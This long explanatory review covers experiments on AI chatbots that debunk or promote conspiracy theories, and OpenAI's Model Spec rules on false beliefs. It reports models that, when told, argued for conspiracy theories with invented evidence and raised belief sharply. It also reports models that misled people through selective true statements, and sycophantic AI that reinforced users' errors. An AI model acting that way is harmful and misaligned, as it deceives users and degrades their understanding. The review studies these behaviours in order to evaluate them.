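*Instructions to "street epistemologist" chatbot* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) gives Chip's script. Chip had to ask one question at a time and never praise or evaluate the answers. It asked what the person meant by the belief, whether it mattered to them, how they came to hold it and what doubts they had. It then asked how they would view evidence against it, gently challenged their assumptions and summarised the conversation. Meyer and colleagues had told participants that Chip would only ask questions and not state facts or opinions.

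In one conversation that Meyer and colleagues published, a man believed that somebody had murdered Jeffrey Epstein to protect his criminal network. Chip asked what he would do if evidence turned up for the official cause of death, and he replied that undeniable proof would force him to accept it. A debunking AI would then have offered some evidence, but Chip moved on to the next question. Another participant began by asking Chip what it thought about hidden cures. Chip did not answer, but the participant later described almost taking a dangerous medicine that a doctor had prescribed. That experience helps explain the distrust, and the participant might never have mentioned it to a chatbot that began by listing facts.

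Belief fell by a statistically significant amount in every group. Meyer and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups, so talking to Chip worked about as well as filling in a text box alone. In their regression table of 1,236 people, belief fell 0.06 points more after the chat than after reflecting on food, with a confidence interval from about 0.26 points less to 0.37 more. Listing reservations had the largest effect, with belief falling 0.30 points more than after reflecting on food, but this could also be chance.

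A rough calculation from the same table suggests that belief fell by about half a point out of 10 after the chat, or five points on a 100-point scale. Some of this is probably ordinary drift, but it is hard to tell how much because no group rated its theory twice without a chat in between.

Nobody in this experiment received facts, so it can't directly compare questioning with factual challenge. The debunking conversations in *Just the Facts* lowered belief by 10.9 and 14.6 points, two or three times as much as the chat with Chip. The comparison is loose because the scales differed, and Meyer and colleagues chose each person's theory from a list instead of asking the person to name one.

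*Just the Facts* includes a closer comparison. Most participants wrote out their evidence before rating their theory, but one group rated it first. The average rating was 80.5 among those who wrote first and 82.5 among those who rated first. The difference could easily be chance, and it is much smaller than the effect of the conversation that followed. Explaining a belief doesn't seem to weaken it much unless somebody responds to the explanation.

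An AI may produce most of the reduction in belief by responding to people's reasons, without asking questions or holding a conversation. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, some participants read a single AI message that responded to their reasons and asked no questions, and they could not reply. Their belief fell 10.3 points more than the control group's, about 79 per cent of the effect of the full conversation. The likely range for that share is 58 per cent to slightly over 100 per cent, so conversation may add something.

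Questioning also does not distinguish well between true and false beliefs. Meyer and colleagues found that people's confidence in the food statements fell about as much as their confidence in the conspiracy theories. People asked to list their doubts about something will usually find a few, whether or not it is true. A chatbot that gives evidence can at least argue harder against false beliefs than true ones. Meyer and colleagues point out that a chatbot that states no facts can't mislead people with made-up ones, and they think questioning respects people's autonomy. They also accept that somebody could use the same questions to weaken true beliefs.

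Questioning had no detectable effect on the third of participants most inclined to conspiratorial thinking, or on people who said being right about the theory was extremely important to them. Factual challenge seems to work better on committed believers. In the 2024 experiments, the factual conversation worked even on the tenth of participants with the most conspiratorial outlook.

### Drawing out people's own reasons

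Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, and doctors sometimes use it with patients who are hesitant about vaccines. The counsellor uses open questions, affirmation and reflective listening, but can also share information, which practitioners of street epistemology avoid doing.

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two chatbots that discussed the HPV vaccine with parents. GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations for how well they followed motivational interviewing, and both chatbots scored highly overall. They shared a lot of knowledge, used a moderate amount of affirmation and reflective listening, and rarely summarised what the parent had said. Parents were more willing to vaccinate their children after conversations with more affirmation and knowledge sharing.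 In a separate analysis, parents were also more willing when the chatbot involved trusted experts or discussed herd immunity, and less willing when it used active listening or a personalised approach.

The trial did not randomly assign these techniques, and the chatbots may have listened more to parents who had more objections. Still, the results give no reason to think that listening can replace information. The poor results for deep canvassing in the political conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this.

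### Saying nothing about whether the belief is true

None of these experiments had an AI respond warmly to someone's theory without addressing whether it was true. The closest substitute is the control group, which talked with the AI about something else. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, belief in this group fell by only 1.4 points. Of the 197 people in it who started above the midpoint of the scale, three ended below it, compared with 75 of 324 after the debunking conversation. Because belief changed so little in the control group, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did not include one.

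This suggests that a belief changes little when the chatbot says nothing about it. But people in the control group never raised their theory with the chatbot. They chatted about firefighters or their pets, and the researchers had told the model to avoid conspiracy theories in some of these conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot about a theory and receives only sympathy may take the lack of disagreement as agreement.

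There is a little evidence that people can mistake an AI's disagreement for agreement. In one version of the debunking conversation, the AI clearly said it thought the theory was false but gave no evidence. When participants in this version explained their reaction, 12.9 per cent were classified as thinking the AI had merely confirmed what they already believed, compared with 7.5 per cent in the other versions. The difference is barely significant, and the AI model that classified the answers sometimes made mistakes with this category. But if people can mistake a gentle denial for agreement, they should mistake silence for agreement even more easily.

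A sympathetic chatbot can also drift into flattery. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as evidence that confirmed people's guesses, making them more confident but no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies in which 1,604 people considered personal conflicts where most outside observers thought the user was in the wrong. A flattering AI made them surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

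Flattery doesn't always push people towards extremes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants' beliefs about what other people would choose were slightly less polarised (by 0.11 standard deviations) after they talked with a measurably flattering chatbot. But guessing what others would choose is quite different from judging whether a conspiracy theory is true.

The control conversations also lasted only a few minutes, while people may discuss the same theory with a chatbot for weeks. Belief ratings may be the wrong measure for gentle non-engagement, which could be meant to calm someone or keep them talking. Clinicians who advise against arguing with delusions are talking about people these experiments did not study.

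### Does challenging people backfire?

One argument for gentle questioning is that contradicting people may strengthen their belief, an idea known as the backfire effect. The idea owes much to an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Conservatives who read a correction explaining that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to think that it had them.

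Later research has mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 issues where they expected backfire, and no correction reliably caused it. Nyhan himself has since argued that backfire is rare, and that the bigger problem is that the benefits of corrections fade.

The AI experiments also give little sign that contradiction makes people defensive. Belief fell by 11.9 points even in the version that framed the conversation as a debate. Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell among the fifth of participants who were most certain of their theory at the start. The estimates in the 2024 study did not show a rise in belief for any group the researchers examined.

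Averages could still hide individuals who became more convinced. Among 1,058 participants who received evidence in the first study of *Just the Facts* and commented on it, 474 (45 per cent) did not lower their rating. This number includes both people whose rating stayed the same and people whose rating rose, so it can't show how common increases were. The DebunkBot data can't answer the question either, because they have no control group. Researchers would need to compare the share of people whose belief rose in the treatment and control groups.

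The comments suggest that many of the 474 were unimpressed rather than provoked. Some thought the AI had ignored their points or repeated the official story, and some wanted sources it did not give. Others objected to AI itself, and one wrote, "This technology will kill us all."

Gentle questioning is not clearly safer in this respect. In Meyer and colleagues' study, reflection may have strengthened belief among the most conspiratorial participants, although the changes in that group were not statistically significant.

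A poor argument may carry more risk than a forceful one. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the debunking conversation worked less well on people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak. The effect was about 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in how weak they rated those counterarguments. Hearing bad arguments may have made these people more resistant to better ones, or they may have been so sure of their theory that every argument against it seemed weak.

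## Can the same method make people believe false theories?

In the debunking experiments, the AI argued against theories that were mostly false, so the results can't show whether it changed people's minds because it was right or because it was good at arguing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this by having an AI argue both against conspiracy theories and for them, which they call "bunking". They first reported three experiments as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The July 2026 version, now called *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth and covers 3,996 American adults.

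The researchers looked for people whose belief in a theory could rise or fall. They could not recruit only believers, as they had in 2024, because someone who rates a theory at 90 has only 10 points left to rise. They also could not give one AI to believers and the other to sceptics, because these groups differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory.

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model screened out people whose answers showed firm belief or firm rejection, and only those who rated their theory between 25 and 75 went on. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to an AI that argued for their theory and half to one that argued against it. Except in the third study, the two system prompts differed only in which side the AI argued. Both told the AI to build the strongest case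 it could and allowed it to invent evidence.

### Three experiments with GPT-4o

| | Model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o without most of its safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Study 2 (814 people) | Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Study 3 (818 people) | Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

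In Study 1, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the small difference could be due to chance. The two groups started out alike and ended about 26 points apart. Promoting a theory also raised belief in conspiracy theories the conversation hadn't mentioned.

One participant began with a belief rating of 49 for the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI told them about supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. Their rating rose to 99, and they wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". This case is extreme, since only 7 per cent of people in the bunking group moved by 40 points or more.

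Study 2 tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented this, and they made almost no difference. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily and about as persuasively. It was following its system prompt, so these results don't mean that ChatGPT will defend a conspiracy theory when someone asks about it. But companies and individuals can build their own chatbots on the same models with whatever system prompt they like.

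In Study 3 the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told the AI that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The rise in belief shrank by more than half, while debunking worked almost as well as before.

The instruction weakened bunking in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the bunking conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory. Often it began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was 64 per cent as persuasive as ordinary GPT-4o had been. By a rough calculation, the weaker arguments account for about four points of the seven-point drop in bunking's effect, and the conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory account for the other three.

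The researchers did not randomly assign people between studies, and the participants in Study 3 were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two, so some of the difference could come from who took part. But when the AI was debunking, the Study 3 participants were about as easy to persuade as the earlier ones, so they were probably not just more stubborn.

All of these participants were unsure to begin with, so the experiments don't show whether an AI could persuade someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory.

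### Misleading people with true statements

An AI that had to be truthful still raised belief a little. One explanation is paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define in *Artful Paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying because each statement is true, and from omission because the speaker actively uses true statements to mislead.

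An AI could mislead people about the Kennedy assassination without saying anything false. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that a conspiracy had probably killed the president. The committee relied heavily on a sound recording that seemed to capture an extra shot, and three years later a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected the analysis of that recording. An AI that mentioned the committee's conclusion but left out the panel's would give its listener the wrong idea.

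An argument can use only true claims and still reach a false conclusion, for two reasons. First, a fact supports a theory only if it would be less likely were the theory false, and many suspicious-looking facts are just as likely either way. For example, governments keep classified documents whether or not they are spraying chemicals on people. Second, an argument can leave out evidence. If five facts suggest a plot and fifteen count against it, someone who hears only the five will be misled. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models distort facts, cites research that found the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can also change how people interpret true statements.

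Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used an AI model with web access to check the claims in the conversations. Even in Study 1, where the AI was free to invent evidence, the checker rated only 26.5 per cent of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory as mostly false. Among conversations in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the groups were small (about 100 people each), but the results suggest that an AI can promote a false theory without making many false claims.

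Paltering is also harder to detect than lying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in a sample of the conversations. They agreed less about misleading statements than about any other tactic (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

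Ordinary training may encourage paltering. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a marketplace test, this training nearly doubled the harm an AI assistant's paltering did to users' decisions.

The 2024 fact-check found almost every claim true, but it can't show that the chatbot gave a fair picture, because an AI arguing against a conspiracy theory can also choose its facts selectively. If the theory is partly true, the listener may end up less well informed.

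### Newer models

In Study 4 the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four more advanced models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Three of the models promoted conspiracy theories when told to.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 points | 97 per cent | 41 per cent |
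| Grok 4 | up 20.9 points | 94 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 points | 88 per cent | 89 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | down 14.0 points | 21 per cent | 4 per cent |

When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. These effects are mostly larger than GPT-4o's, perhaps because the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and it was at least as persuasive, which again suggests that persuasion does not require false claims.

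In the conversations where GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theory, by contrast, it argued against the theory 62.5 per cent of the time and refused another 15.6 per cent of the time. People who talked with it ended up believing their theory less, whichever side the researchers had told it to take. So developers can build a capable model that debunks conspiracy theories but mostly won't promote them.

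This reluctance might not extend to other falsehoods. When Jones and colleagues told the slightly older GPT-5 to argue for wrong answers to their questions, it made false statements in 96 per cent of the conversations. The results may differ because a wrong answer about physics seems less harmful than a conspiracy theory, or because OpenAI changed something between the two models.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test, without human participants, that measures only whether a model tries to persuade. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to argue for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control 15 to 20 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never declined. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Claude Opus 4.6, released after Opus 4.5, complied 97 per cent of the time in Study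 4, so newer models are not always more reluctant, although the two tests used different topics.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, and they may behave differently. Kowal and colleagues found that how readily Gemini argued for harmful positions rose and fell from one release to the next, so an older model's results are a poor guide to its successor's behaviour. Safeguards in the leading commercial models also don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a project for an AI safety course, Begmuratov tested four open-weight models on 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade 85 to 100 per cent of the time.

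### Does the truth have any advantage?

The average changes in belief suggest that it has little, unless the AI has to be truthful. But three other results favour debunking.

Debunking produced more large changes than bunking did. In Study 1, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent in the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small changes. It seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to drop theirs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in Study 4.

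Corrections also reversed the effect of bunking. After the final questions, the researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI might have misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. People ended up believing their theory less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points in Study 1 and 3.2 in Study 2. In Study 4 the debunking group also received a correction, and the effect of debunking persisted.

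This is encouraging, but the correction came under ideal conditions. It followed within minutes, it addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get none of this. The researchers also did not check whether the belief returned later.

Debunking had its biggest advantage over bunking in what people said they would post online. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who said they would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who said they would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking by Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points, which could be due to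 chance, and bunking by Gemini raised it by 4 points.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report that when the AI complied with its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking did. Their figure for all conversations is 28 times, but it means little because GPT-5.2 moved people the opposite way from the other three models, leaving the average effect of bunking close to zero.

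People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since posting something false can embarrass them. If so, a bunking campaign might change many minds without producing many posts. But nobody in the experiment posted anything, and people who were unsure about a theory may have had little wish to promote it.

### Which AI did people prefer?

In Study 1, participants thought the bunking AI gave them more new information than the debunking AI did (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and made stronger arguments (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative, but no less biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more after bunking. Study 2 had similar results. This is unsurprising, because the debunking AI challenged an idea that people had found at least partly credible, while the bunking AI agreed with them.

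One sentence in the July 2026 paper reports the opposite result, that in the four studies combined people rated the *debunking* AI higher, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and by 0.09 on trust. This contradicts the results of Studies 1 and 2 and the paper's own discussion, which says that people preferred the bunking AI. The sentence most likely swaps the two groups, because the differences in Studies 1 and 2 are about the same size (an average of about 0.25 across the four ratings, and 0.09 or 0.10 for trust) but always favour bunking. The later studies could instead have reversed the pattern, but a reversal strong enough to change the combined result would be a major finding, and the discussion does not mention one.

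If people do prefer the bunking AI, a developer can't use their ratings to determine which of its chatbots is informing them. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, by about 5 more points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less.

### The AI has to be right

A fall in belief after a conversation with an AI is therefore not evidence that the belief was false. The AI persuades mainly by giving people many relevant facts, which they can't check while chatting. The case for telling a chatbot to challenge false beliefs with facts depends on the chatbot correctly identifying which beliefs are false.

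It is fairly safe to assume that chatbots get famous conspiracy theories right, because people have been writing rebuttals for decades, but recent news is harder. In January 2026, for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, NewsGuard (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims spreading online, and found that they repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims, and some got them wrong even after Full Fact had published its corrections. However, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, the chatbots mostly debunked it and did better than search engines. These tests used different questions, so they don't show whether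 chatbots are getting better.

A chatbot's rating of a claim can also depend on the interface people use. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests which migration erodes. Mainstream biologists reject this idea. Most models gave it between 15 and 45 out of 100, but the fast versions of Grok gave it 70 to 75. In February 2026 one of these versions still gave it 75 through the developer interface but mostly 0 on the website. Grok's answers on the website had also changed sharply within two weeks in 2025, without any public explanation. All the models correctly rated two simpler statements about evolution, so a few easy test questions would not have revealed the problem.

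People are not good at noticing when an AI is wrong. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, they started out about 95 per cent confident in the right answer, and the AI always argued for the wrong one. Among people whose AI had also been wrong on the first four questions, 21 per cent switched to its answer if the researchers had told them the right answer after each question, and 48 per cent switched if they had not. The people who weren't told resisted the AI no better than those whose AI had been right four times in a row, 38 per cent of whom switched. People who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot usually aren't told the right answer afterwards either.

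## What does OpenAI's Model Spec say about false beliefs, and does the evidence fit it?

The researchers in the experiments decided how the AI should treat a false belief, but OpenAI decides this for ChatGPT and publishes its general rules in the Model Spec. Its models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the rules to run up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training sometimes teaches a model something unintended.

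### "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, four months before *Science* published the debunking experiments. One of its default rules was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a model should "inform, not influence", and should make users feel that it has heard them and respects their opinions. If the facts conflict with this aim, the model should still present them, but acknowledge that "the user can believe whatever they want to believe".

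OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. In the preferred reply, the assistant mentions that some people believe this, adds that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user wants to know. When the user insists that the Earth is flat, the ideal answer is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In OpenAI's example of a worse answer, the assistant apologises, refuses to agree and calls the belief a misconception that contradicts the science.

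Neither answer in OpenAI's example contains evidence. The preferred one drops the subject. The other only asserts that evidence exists, like the conversations in *Just the Facts* in which the AI contradicted people without giving facts. The example leaves out the approach that worked best in the experiments, giving evidence, which here would mean explaining how we know that the Earth is round.

OpenAI was itself unsure about this rule and asked for feedback on it in particular, because the rule raised questions about a model's responsibility to avoid reinforcing misinformation and about "how factuality should be determined". In a discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* on the forum LessWrong, one critic accused the draft of "bothsidesism", presenting two sides of every question as if they deserved equal weight. Another participant thought the approach was well-intentioned but crude, and wanted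 models to learn the difference between facts and values.

### Facts, but no unrequested persuasion

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule with a chapter called "Seek the truth together". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company linked the new version to intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate any subject, however controversial.

By late 2025 the chapter separated facts from values. OpenAI used "Is the Earth flat?" as its example of a factual question, and told models to answer such questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". On a moral question such as euthanasia, a model should generally set out the considerations without taking a side. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

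Other rules in the chapter make it hard to justify staying silent about a false belief. Under the rule against flattery, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question. The model can sympathise with why someone might hold a view, but should not change its own position just to agree. The honesty rule covers lying by omission, meaning deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. OpenAI also lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way a model could steer people.

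OpenAI still kept a limit on persuasion. A model may explain that no factual evidence supports a theory, but should not condemn it wholesale or "try to persuade the user". The limit does not apply when the user asks for an argument. In one example, a user says taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind, and the model should give reasons in favour of taxes. OpenAI's example of a bad answer is "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" In 2024, OpenAI had recommended almost the same sentence as a reply to the person who thought the Earth was flat, although that person had not asked for a debate.

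### The rule on delusions and mania

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended its rule on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the rule, now titled "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", models should "affirm a user's emotional experience" but not affirm or escalate "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress".

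OpenAI gives an example of a user who says that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no sign of distress. In the recommended reply, the model remarks that the user seems to have noticed a strong link, then suggests an ordinary explanation, that people's minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences. It also asks whether there have been times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. This question is about whether the belief is true, much like one a street epistemologist would ask.

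In a second version, the belief has begun to cause stress, and the user asks why the newscasters may be targeting them. The recommended reply offers sympathy but no reasons. The model says that people under stress sometimes have such experiences, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives crisis contacts. OpenAI marks the reply about coincidences as flawed here because it ignores the user's distress.

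In the last example, someone feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day to get closer to universal truths. The model should point out the lack of sleep, encourage rest and suggest talking to a professional or a loved one, rather than look up flights.

The rule forbids a model from agreeing with a delusion but does not forbid questioning it. In OpenAI's examples, the model tests the belief when the person is calm and offers support when the person is distressed. Gentle non-engagement fairly describes the replies to people in distress, but not what OpenAI wants for false beliefs in general, although the 2024 flat Earth example came close to it.

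### Revisions in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". For example, someone who asks which studio NASA used to film the moon landing takes for granted that it was staged. People often bring up conspiracy theories this way, without asking whether they are true.

A larger revision followed on 29 October, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these as a way for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". By that definition,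 a model supports people's agency when it gives them evidence about a theory they believe.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new and old versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists no change to the rules on delusions or factual questions, though it mentions unspecified adjustments to some defaults. OpenAI may therefore have reworded parts of the 2025 text, but it does not seem to have changed its approach.

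Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples on delusions have a similar weakness, because few people would mistake the belief that newscasters can read minds for an ordinary political opinion.

### Which rules apply to whom?

Someone who thinks officials hid the truth about Kennedy's death has a view about a public event that millions of others share. Like most people who hold a conspiracy theory, they come under the Model Spec's rules on facts, flattery and honesty. These rules are defaults, which users and developers (people or companies that build products on OpenAI's model) can override with an explicit instruction. The rule on delusions and mania has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it.

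It is less clear whether the rule on delusions covers frightening conspiracy theories. Read literally, it would cover a parent who thinks that aircraft are spraying poison over the town, because that belief is ungrounded and could well cause distress. But the rule's title and all its examples concern people who show signs of mental illness, which suggests that OpenAI meant it to apply more narrowly.

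The narrower reading also fits the evidence better. The rules on honesty and flattery already stop a model from agreeing with the parent, so the literal reading would add little protection. The literal reading could also do some harm, because a model that copied the reply to the stressed newscaster viewer would suggest seeing a clinician to someone with a common mistaken view, which many people would find condescending. The parent would also miss an explanation of aircraft trails that might be reassuring.

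These rules give developers a good deal of freedom. The 2024 researchers acted as developers when they wrote a system prompt telling GPT-4 Turbo to persuade people, and the rules, which came later, would allow such a prompt. They also seem to allow some prompts that promote false theories. OpenAI tells models to comply with developers "without trying to police the truth", but warns that developers who use a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. Its rules on hateful and extremist content would rule out promoting some theories, but probably not a moon landing hoax. In practice, GPT-5.2 mostly did not promote conspiracy theories when told to, so it was stricter than the text seems to require.

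### Why the evidence favours a factual answer

For ordinary believers, the experiments support a rule that models should answer with facts. Evidence lowered belief, while belief barely changed in control groups that talked about something other than the theory. Most participants also tolerated an AI disagreeing with them, but they were paid, and ordinary users can leave without losing money.

Such a rule also guards against flattery. A model that drifts towards agreeing with users will do so most easily on subjects they care about. According to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free ChatGPT users on the day it published the October 2026 rules, partly to make the model less flattering.

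The 2024 researchers told their AI to persuade, but belief fell about as far when the AI only gave information. A model that follows OpenAI's ban on unrequested persuasion should therefore keep most of the effect.

This finding also exposes a difficulty in OpenAI's rule that models should support people's thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", because relevant facts influence conclusions even when no one intends them to. The ban on persuasion does not stop its models from changing what users believe, but it does affect how they do so. An AI that tries only to persuade may mislead people with true statements. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as steering, so a model that informs people properly has to include facts that support the other side.

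### Consent, scale and the user's own judgement

People in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to take part in research. Someone who mentions a moon landing hoax while asking ChatGPT for help with homework has not agreed to take part in research. Even in the experiments, most participants had not agreed to a persuasion attempt, because the researchers usually did not reveal the aim until the end. This lack of consent is a good reason not to copy the 2024 system prompt into a general chatbot.

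It is a weaker reason to withhold evidence, since a person who tells a chatbot that NASA faked the landings can expect a reply that includes facts about them. Asking permission first may not make the conversation much less persuasive, since telling participants about the AI's aim did not clearly weaken the effect. A model could therefore ask whether the user wants to go through the evidence. Nobody knows how many people would accept, but most visitors to DebunkBot left early.

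The concern about scale is more serious. If a chatbot has a billion users and one in a hundred tells it about a conspiracy theory, that is ten million people. If they responded like the participants in Study 1, the chatbot would move about a quarter of them, or 2.5 million, below the midpoint of the belief scale. The real number would probably be much lower, because most would not finish a debate. But no newspaper editor or teacher has such direct influence over so many individual beliefs, and a company could use that influence to serve its own interests.

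Mistakes would also spread. If the chatbot were wrong about one theory in fifty, it would give 200,000 of those people a well-argued case against something true. Other friends may correct a friend's mistake, but everyone who asks the same model is likely to hear the same error. OpenAI explains its preference for neutrality partly in these terms, writing that an AI assistant is meant to "assist humanity, not to shape it".

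Staying silent would not avoid the problem, though, because most of the ten million people would keep their false beliefs, and some would take the model's silence for agreement. A model that answers factual questions at all already shapes what people believe. A model used at this scale needs to be accurate and open to outside scrutiny. Publishing the rules helps, and OpenAI's March 2026 article repeats the company's commitment never to use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if they can detect a breach, and the unexplained change in Grok's ratings of a claim about ethnic groups shows how hard that can be.

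Some conspiracy theories are true, and a model that relies on the best published sources will be late to recognise them. In 1960, someone who suspected the CIA of secretly drugging people would have found no reliable publication to confirm it. A model following OpenAI's rules could have correctly told that person that there was no public evidence, but it would have been wrong to add that the suspicion was false. The 2024 system prompt encouraged that mistake. OpenAI's rule is better on this point, as long as models distinguish "there is no evidence for this" from "this did not happen". They can usually say both about the supposed moon landing hoax, but not about an event from last week.

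The last argument for restraint is that people have a right to make up their own minds. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". In March 2026, it similarly argued that a model should not decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in charge of very broad moral judgments.

That argument is stronger for moral questions than for factual ones like the shape of the Earth, where it is weak. People need information to judge for themselves, and withholding evidence because it might change their minds is hardly respectful. The October 2026 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, sensibly says that a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information and can bring that information up. But the model should not act as though the user had already reached the conclusion it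 predicts, since a model that privately decides what people really want is "risking paternalism or worse". So a model can show someone the evidence on a conspiracy theory, but should let them decide what to make of it.

### A user who thinks the moon landing was faked

Suppose a user claims that NASA faked the moon landing, citing the waving flag and the lack of wind on the Moon. The table lists four replies a model could give, judged by OpenAI's rules as of late 2025.

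| The model's reply | Do the rules allow it? | Closest test in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees: "Good eye. A flag can't wave without air, so they must have filmed it on Earth." | No, unless the user has explicitly asked for the case for a hoax | When GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 12 to 14 points among people who were unsure |
| It avoids the question: "Lots of people wonder about that. What got you interested in space?" | Probably not, because the model withholds facts that matter | Control conversations about other subjects, in which belief barely changed |
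| It gives evidence once and answers questions: "The landings were real. A rod along the top held the flag out, and it swung when the astronauts twisted the pole. They also brought back 382 kilograms of rock, which scientists in many countries have studied." | Yes | A single message that answered people's reasons lowered belief by 10.3 points, and a conversation that only informed them lowered it by 11.6 |
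| It campaigns: it gives the same evidence, returns to it when the user asks for a recipe, and raises it again the following week | No, unless the user or a developer asks for this | None. The 2024 AI tried hard to persuade, but stopped after three rounds |

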